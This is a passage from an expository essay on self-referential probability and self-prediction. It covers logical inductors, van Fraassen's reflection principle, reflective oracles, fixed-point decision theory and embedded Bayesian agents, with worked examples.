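A logical inductor is a program, so T contains sentences about its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues' self-knowledge theorem concerns a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … and bounds aₙ and bₙ that an efficient program can list. Choose margins δₙ that shrink to 0. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

- If Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ and bₙ by more than δₙ, the agent gives the sentence "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" a probability above 1 − εₙ.
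- If Pₙ(φₙ) is outside these bounds by more than δₙ, the agent gives that sentence a probability below εₙ.

Like Christiano's scheme, the theorem guarantees nothing about a price at the edge of the interval, which is where liar sentences have their prices. For a fixed threshold p and each day n, let χₙ be a sentence equivalent to "Pₙ(χₙ) < p". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(χₙ) approaches p.

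Suppose p is 0.8. A share of χₙ pays $1 if its price on day n is below 80 cents, and nothing otherwise. Traders would buy the share if its price were clearly below 80 cents, because it would be sure to pay, and sell if the price were clearly above. The price must therefore be so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on, and the share should look about 80% likely to pay.

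Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a situation in which a friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely you think the claim "At ten tomorrow morning, you will give this claim a probability below 80%" is to be true. As you become confident that the claim is true, you have reason to lower your probability, and as you become confident that it is false, you have reason to raise it. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell what the scanner will show.

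Christiano's agent gives g a probability exactly equal to its threshold, so g is false. The sentences χₙ, however, can be true for some days n and false for others. Each has an ordinary truth value, which the agent can later find by calculating precisely enough the probability it originally gave that sentence.

### Trust in later beliefs

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle about how an agent should regard its own future probabilities:

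P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) = a) = a

If you learn that tomorrow you will think rain is 70% likely, you should think it is 70% likely now. This principle is a probabilistic analogue of the trust axiom, since it treats your later opinion as a reliable guide to the truth. The standard objection is that later opinions may have bad causes. If you expect to take a drug that makes people confident they can fly, you shouldn't conclude that you will be able to fly.

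Van Fraassen regarded the version in which both probabilities belong to the same moment as uncontroversial. Cieśliński and colleagues show that it makes their base system inconsistent. The proof again uses the sentence λ, which is true exactly when P(λ) is below 1. If the agent gave "P(λ) = 1" a positive probability, the principle would require λ to have probability 1 given that P(λ) = 1. But λ is false if P(λ) = 1, so the system proves that "P(λ) = 1" has probability 0. Since "P(λ) = 1" is equivalent to ¬λ, it follows that P(λ) is 1. By necessitation, the agent is then certain that P(λ) = 1, which contradicts the earlier result that "P(λ) = 1" has probability 0.

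They consider this a problem for the original principle too. If the agent gets no new evidence and has no other reason to change its mind, its later probabilities will be the same as its present ones. Campbell-Moore has shown that replacing the exact value a with an interval from a to b doesn't help if the interval includes its endpoints.

A weaker form of the principle requires only that an agent's present probability for a claim match its estimate of its later probability for that claim. Defenders argue that a bookmaker could exploit any agent who violates this requirement. Critics reply that the argument assumes agents are certain of their own probabilities. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) trace the disagreement to whether agents who lack this certainty are still known to act reliably on their probabilities.

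Logical inductors satisfy this form approximately. For a later day f(n) that the agent can compute in reasonable time, Pₙ(φₙ) gets ever closer to the agent's expectation of P_f(n)(φₙ) as n grows. But an agent can meet this condition without trusting its future self. For example, it could give φ a probability of ½ and expect to become certain of φ if φ is false and certain of ¬φ if φ is true. Its expected later probability would be ½, the same as its current one, even though it expects to become certain of the wrong answer.

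Trust requires something closer to van Fraassen's principle: given that my later probability for φ will be above p, my present probability for φ should be at least p. This principle fails for the liar sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below p". The sentence is false if the later probability will be above p, so an agent given that condition should assign it a probability near 0. The present agent can do better than its later self because the condition gives it exact information about a probability that its later self knows only approximately.

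Garrabrant and colleagues' self-trust theorem therefore blurs the condition. Let w be 0 if the later probability is p or less, 1 if it is above p + δ, and in between let w rise steadily from 0 to 1. The theorem compares two expectations:

expected value of (w if φ is true, and 0 if not) ≥ p × expected value of w

The inequality holds up to an error that shrinks to 0 as the days pass. If w could only be 0 or 1, the inequality would be the principle in the previous paragraph, multiplied out to avoid dividing by zero. With a fixed δ, the liar sentence is harmless, because its later price will be so close to p that w, and therefore both sides of the inequality, will be almost 0. For ordinary sentences, the agent trusts its later self much as van Fraassen wanted. If it is told that it will later think φ more than 95% likely, it then thinks φ at least about 95% likely, even if it considered φ improbable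 before.

The theorem concerns the prices that the agent's program will compute, not what a damaged computer might display, so it is compatible with the drug example. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the agent never proves that its later conclusions are true.

### Guarantees for the long run

These results say little about any particular day.

| Property of a logical inductor | When it holds |
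|---|---|
| A program can compute the prices, which lie between 0 and 1 | every day |
| The price of a sentence stops changing | only in the limit |
| The prices are coherent | exactly only in the limit |
| It knows its own prices | with errors that shrink to 0 over the days |
| It prices the liar sentences near p | with errors that shrink to 0 |
| It agrees with its expected later prices and trusts them | with errors that shrink to 0 |

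On day 17, the agent may still give "φ and ψ" a probability of 12% and ψ alone only 1%, because it hasn't learned how "and" works for these sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how fast the errors shrink are poor. The theorems also concern infinite sequences of sentences, so they imply nothing about a single sentence such as "you assign this a probability below 30% on day 12".

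An agent that relies on a logical inductor for one important decision thus has no guarantee that the inductor has learned enough by then. The same problem makes logical inductors a poor fit for updateless agents, which act on their earliest beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues add that it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about what would follow from something false. An agent needs such beliefs to compare actions, because it must consider actions it won't take.

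## What can an agent believe when the belief changes what it does?

A logical inductor's prices can affect whether the sentences they price are true, and an agent's belief about its own action can affect the action in the same way. Let p be the agent's credence that it will do 1, and let f(p) be the chance that it does 1 if it has that credence. A correct self-prediction is a solution of the equation

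f(p) = p

Whether a solution exists depends on how the agent responds to its credence p that it will do 1. The contrary agent does 1 only when p is below 0.5, and a compliant agent does so only when p is above 0.5. A complacent agent becomes less likely to do 1 as p rises, with probability f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p.

| Credence p | Contrary agent's f(p) | Compliant agent's f(p) | Complacent agent's f(p) |
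|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5625 | 0 | 1 | 0.5625 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

The contrary agent has no correct credence, because f(p) is 1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The compliant agent has two, 0 and 1. The complacent agent has exactly one, 0.5625.

If f is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one solution, as it did for sentences built with Łukasiewicz's connectives. The contrary agent has no correct credence only because its behaviour changes abruptly as p changes. If its chance of doing 1 fell steadily from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51, then 0.5 would be a correct credence.

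### Devices that defy predictions

A contrary agent is easy to build. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light that takes a prediction of which light it will flash as input, then flashes the other one. The box seems to conflict with determinism. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future from the laws of nature and the state of every particle. If this intelligence has to feed its prediction into the box, the prediction will be wrong.

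Ismael replies that determinism doesn't imply that anyone inside the universe could be such an intelligence. In Newtonian physics, no list of past events determines what happens next, because an event missing from the list might interfere, and no amount of observation can show that the list is complete. In special relativity, influences that the predictor could not yet have observed can reach the box before it acts.

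This matters less for a simple box whose rule f everyone knows. Such a box is hard to predict because the prediction is one of the causes of what it does, so the predictor would first have to predict its own prediction. An observer who tells the box nothing can predict it easily from the prediction p that someone else feeds in. The observer only has to calculate f(p), while the predictor has to find a p that equals f(p).

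In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács draws the much stronger conclusion that no physical agent can predict itself. In Takács's example, a superintelligent predictor has to press a red or a blue button at 11:59 to say which of two bulbs will light at noon, and a circuit called the Negator then lights the other bulb. The philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers say the predictor fails because it reveals its prediction. Takács objects that an agent can't keep a prediction about itself secret from itself. Following Donald MacKay, Takács argues that learning the prediction changes the agent's brain, so a prediction calculated from the brain's earlier state may no longer hold. The agent would learn each new prediction too, so its predictions could never catch up with the changes in its brain.

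A change in the brain need not change the decision, so the argument doesn't show that self-prediction is impossible. For example, a compliant agent that learns it will do 1 does 1. If f(p) = p has a solution, the agent can stop recalculating there, because recalculating from that p gives p again.

Takács also relies on Victor Gijsbers, who traces the paradox to Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Takács infers from this that nothing can ever predict a deterministic system. But Turing's proof implies only that any predictor meant to work for all programs is wrong about at least one. A program that prints "I will do 2" and then does 2 has predicted itself correctly. The defiant devices do establish Askell's conclusion from the example of Bob the rebel, that no predictor can be right about every agent that learns its predictions.

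### Reflective oracles

The contrary agent needs to know exactly which side of 0.5 its credence is on. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe a predictor that withholds just this information. Their machines output 0 or 1, can toss coins, and can consult an imaginary device O, the oracle. A machine asks O about a machine M and a fraction p: is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p? O is reflective if it answers as follows for every M that is certain to halt, even if M consults O itself:

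- If the probability is greater than p, O answers 1 (yes).
- If the probability is less than p, O answers 0 (no).
- If the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

Now let M query O about itself with p = 0.5 and output the opposite of the answer. Suppose O answers yes with probability q, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 0.5, O would have to answer yes every time, and M would never output 1. If it were below 0.5, O would have to answer no every time, and M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictions, so 1 − q is exactly 0.5, and O answers yes or no with equal probability. M outputs the opposite of O's answer on every run, but O's answers are never false, because both answers are acceptable at exactly 0.5.

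To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues start from an arbitrary guess. The guess assigns every machine M a number e(M) for its probability of outputting 1, and every question a probability that O answers yes. They then define which new guesses count as corrections of the old one:

1. The new probability of a yes to the question about M and p is 1 if e(M) is greater than p, 0 if it is less, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
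2. The new e(M) comes from looking one step ahead. If M begins by tossing a coin that lands heads a third of the time, the new value is a third of the old value for the machine that continues after heads, plus two thirds of the old value for the one that continues after tails. If M begins with a question to O, the probabilities of the two answers serve as the weights. If M halts, the new value is its output.

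A guess that is one of its own corrections describes a reflective oracle. Such a guess exists by Kakutani's theorem, which Christiano and others had used to construct self-referential probabilities. The proof works only if the oracle can answer at random. If e(M) approaches p from above along a sequence of guesses, O answers yes throughout, and if it approaches from below, O answers no. For the theorem to apply, the rule for e(M) = p must allow yes, no, and any random mixture of the two.

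No program can be a reflective oracle. If one were, a machine could calculate the probability that the oracle would answer yes to the question about that machine, and then do the opposite with certainty, like the original contrary agent, instead of acting on a random answer. But *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means that a program can produce better and better approximations to their answers but can't calculate how close those approximations are.

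An agent can also use the oracle O to choose between two actions. In an example from Fallenstein and colleagues, action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, which are 1 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. A machine E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, which is below 0.5 because action 1 is worse. The agent queries O on whether E outputs 1 with a probability above 0.5 and takes the action matching the answer, so it takes action 0 and earns $20. The agent computes each action's payoff by substituting that action for its own output in a model of the world, so it never reasons from a proof that it won't take the action.

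The world can contain other agents of the same kind. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins otherwise. If both were deterministic and predicted each other perfectly, the loser would always have reason to switch. With a reflective oracle, each plays heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. For every Nash equilibrium, some oracle also makes the agents play it.

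This requires all players to consult the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls the assumption critical but hard to justify. Two players with different oracles could each expect a different equilibrium.

### Choosing among beliefs that would come true

A compliant machine asks O the same question about itself and outputs the answer it gets. O may always answer yes, always answer no, or answer yes half the time. All three satisfy the definition, so which one occurs depends on the oracle and not on the machine's goals.

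An agent with preferences could make the choice itself. Ismael imagines asking a predictor, "What answer are you about to display?" Whatever it displays is correct, so it can choose the answer whose effects it likes best. Ismael thinks our decisions are self-fulfilling predictions of this kind. *On decision-prediction fixed points* makes a similar proposal and gives the example of self-confidence. People who believe they can improve work at it and improve, while people who doubt it give up.

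Demski's fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, turns this into a rule. The agent can't start from an ordinary probability distribution, because it might happen to start with a bad self-fulfilling belief. It starts instead with a function b, which takes any distribution p that the agent might adopt and returns the probabilities that would be accurate if it did. The agent then chooses p by two requirements:

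- **Epistemic:** b(p) = p, so the belief doesn't refute itself.
- **Instrumental:** among the distributions that pass this test, p has the highest expected utility.

Suppose a compliant agent gets $10 for doing 1 and $5 for doing 2. It can believe that it will certainly do 1 or that it will certainly do 2, and it picks the first belief. If we swap the payoffs, it picks the second, whereas the obedient three-line program did 1 whatever the payoffs were. The epistemic requirement rules out ordinary wishful thinking. Someone with a lottery ticket can't choose to believe that the ticket will win, because its chance of winning is the same whatever they believe.

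Demski requires b to be continuous so that some p is sure to pass the first test. An agent that knows it is contrary must then represent its behaviour as a very steep fall rather than a jump, which Demski regards as a limit on its self-knowledge. FixDT also needs no separate list of actions. If a robot's motor switches on whenever the robot is more than 75% confident that the motor will switch on, the robot can start the motor by adopting that belief.

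Demski doubts, however, that such a robot could learn what it controls, because it observes only what happens under the belief it adopts. The compliant agent, for example, might consider two hypotheses about itself. The true one says that credences 0 and 1 are both self-fulfilling. The false one says that the chance of doing 1 is always half the credence. If the agent gives the false hypothesis three quarters of the weight and averages the two, a credence of 1 leads to a predicted chance of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, so credence 1 no longer passes the test. Credence 0 still does, so the agent adopts it and does 2. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the agent never gets evidence against the false one.

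A reader objected that this is no worse than other things an agent never finds out. For example, if doing a handstand with a burning banknote between one's toes created utopia, nobody would discover that either. Demski accepted the comparison and said the difficulty may be unavoidable. But being unable to discover that it controls a motor is a much more basic gap in an agent's knowledge.

Some solutions are easier to learn than others. Suppose the compliant agent responds gradually, with f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. The solutions are 0, 0.5 and 1. If the agent starts with a credence of 0.6 and keeps replacing it with the resulting chance, the credence rises to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and on towards 1. From 0.4 it falls towards 0. Experience therefore supports hypotheses that push the credence towards 0 or 1, but not a hypothesis that holds it at 0.5. This is a problem if the agent wants a solution that experience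 pushes it away from.

Demski illustrates this with a news network that forecasts bank runs. Its forecasts influence depositors, and about 5% more runs occur than it forecasts. Honest forecasters keep raising their numbers to match, and the runs increase too. The network could forecast 10% fewer runs than it expects, but its forecasts would then no longer be its real probabilities, and viewers who noticed could add the 10% back. One could also build the correction into whatever carries out the agent's decisions, but that part would need a way to rank outcomes, so it might as well make the decisions itself.

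### Predicting what one has good reason to do

Hieronymi (2026) argues in *Prediction and Decision* that a prediction cannot take the place of a decision. You can predict that you will lose a match, or you can decide to lose it. Either way you expect to lose, but the prediction rests on evidence, such as your opponent's skill, while the decision rests on the reasons you see for losing. Even if neuroscientists had put a chip in your brain and you were sure they would make you go for a walk, your prediction would not get you walking. To walk intentionally, you would still have to decide to.

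Hieronymi also rejects the thesis that deliberation excludes prediction. She starts from happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. For example, you may be certain that you will accept a job before you have decided to. Philosophers usually discuss cases like Professor Procrastinate, who has good reason to write a review but predicts that he won't.

The argument depends on distinguishing whether an outcome is certain from whether your decision can affect it. A genetic condition may have a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever you decide. But you may be certain that you will take a job, even though it depends entirely on your decision, because you are certain how you will decide.

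Hieronymi uses a case of testimony to answer the objection that in such cases you have already made the decision and your certainty comes from it. A close friend tells you that you will adopt a child, and you believe it because the friend knows you well. You haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons as the friend expects you to. As you come to appreciate those reasons, you grow more confident in the prediction, and you don't need to set it aside to decide.

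This is a convincing counterexample to a general ban on predicting one's choice, because the prediction has almost no effect on the action (f is nearly flat). If your reasons would lead you to adopt the child with probability 0.99 whatever you expected, then 0.99 is the only correct credence, and learning it doesn't change the probability. FixDT is for cases where the credence affects the action, such as a jump you will manage only if you are confident.

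The cases that turn out well are harder to reproduce in a program. Hieronymi says that someone who decides to tell the truth need not seriously consider a future in which they lie. But an agent that compares expected payoffs needs a payoff for every option, including any it assigns probability 0.

In the unhappy cases, the evidence suggests that the agent will do one thing while the reasons favor doing another. Hieronymi recommends changing the evidence if possible. Procrastinate could make a bet that raises the cost of not writing the review, or decline the invitation. White had suggested something similar for the person who emails their mother instead of calling. Hieronymi thinks the fault in such cases is that people can't rely on themselves to decide as they now think best, not that they treat their future decision as predictable.

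### Agents that learn to predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that learn about themselves and their surroundings together. The theory builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI assigns a prior probability to every environment that a program could simulate, giving simpler environments higher probability, and plans the best response. It treats its own policy as outside the environment. No program can compute AIXI, so its hypotheses don't include an environment that contains a second AIXI.

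Each hypothesis of an embedded Bayesian agent describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. A universe is a probability distribution over sequences in which the agent's actions alternate with its percepts, which are its observations and rewards. The agent gives each universe a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each percept and after each of its own actions. The weighted average of the universes predicts what the agent will do next and what it will then observe.

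Its actions are therefore evidence about the world. Suppose the agent plays the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 2 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection, and 3 and 0 if only one player defects. It thinks the other player may be a copy of itself, so it assigns probability 0.45 each to "both cooperate" and "both defect", and 0.05 to each of the two mixed outcomes. If it cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.9, so its expected payoff from cooperating is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Its expected payoff from defecting is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so it cooperates. If it didn't treat its own action as evidence, it would expect the other player to cooperate half the time whatever it did, and it would defect. Meulemans and colleagues choose the version that treats actions as evidence, partly because it makes cooperation possible. Gaifman would object that the agent is using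 its own choice as a reason.

The agent must be able to condition on actions it won't take. Meulemans and colleagues assume "a grain of uncertainty", meaning that every possible history has a probability above 0. The agent can meet this assumption by giving some probability to a universe in which everything happens at random. The assumption, like an agent's slight doubt about its own hardware, prevents division by zero but doesn't make the resulting expectations reasonable.

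The main theorem also assumes a grain of truth, which means there is a constant C > 0 such that the agent's probability for every history is at least C times the true probability. This holds if the true universe is among the hypotheses. Under these assumptions, the agent's predictions of both its actions and its percepts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. In the long run, its credences about itself come arbitrarily close to solving f(p) = p.

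The grain of truth is hard to guarantee because the true universe contains the agent, whose actions depend on its hypotheses. If the agent's own policy is missing from those hypotheses, adding it changes the agent's predictions, which may change its policy to another that is missing. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem with an oracle much like the reflective one. It answers whether the agent's own weighted average gives the next bit a probability above some threshold, and it may answer at random if the two are equal. The universes are programs that can consult this oracle. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any suitable prior over these programs, such an oracle exists and the agent's predictions converge to the truth in every one of these universes.

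Before each step, one of these programs queries the oracle about whether the agent's predictor gives 1 a probability above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The theorem covers this agent too. If the prediction were above 0.5, the chance of 1 would be 0, and if it were below 0.5, the chance would be 1, so the error would be at least 0.5 in both cases. The errors can therefore vanish only if the prediction is eventually exactly 0.5 at every step and the oracle answers yes to about half of the queries.

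Before each bit of output, a program in this construction must set a limit on how many queries it will make. Agents in these universes can therefore look only a limited number of steps ahead, and rely on their self-prediction for what they will do after that. Reflective oracles avoid this restriction and also allow agents with different priors to interact. However, they treat a program that may never halt as if it would output 0 or 1, and divide the probability that it never halts arbitrarily between the two.

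Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows another advantage of a predictor that belongs to its own class of hypotheses. Consider a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule that a program could compute. Solomonoff induction, the standard predictor for computable sequences, can fail to learn that the even bits repeat. Kusum constructs a hypothesis that follows the rule for the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the odd ones. With a reflective oracle, this hypothesis is in the predictor's class, so the predictor's total error can exceed the hypothesis's by at most a fixed amount. The predictor therefore learns the rule for the even bits without needing a rule for the odd ones.

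Meulemans and colleagues also prove that when several embedded agents with a grain of truth interact, they come arbitrarily close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, which are nearly correct about what actually happens but may be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. For example, an agent may wrongly believe that any departure from its present policy would be a disaster. It therefore never departs from the policy, so it predicts itself perfectly and never discovers its mistake.
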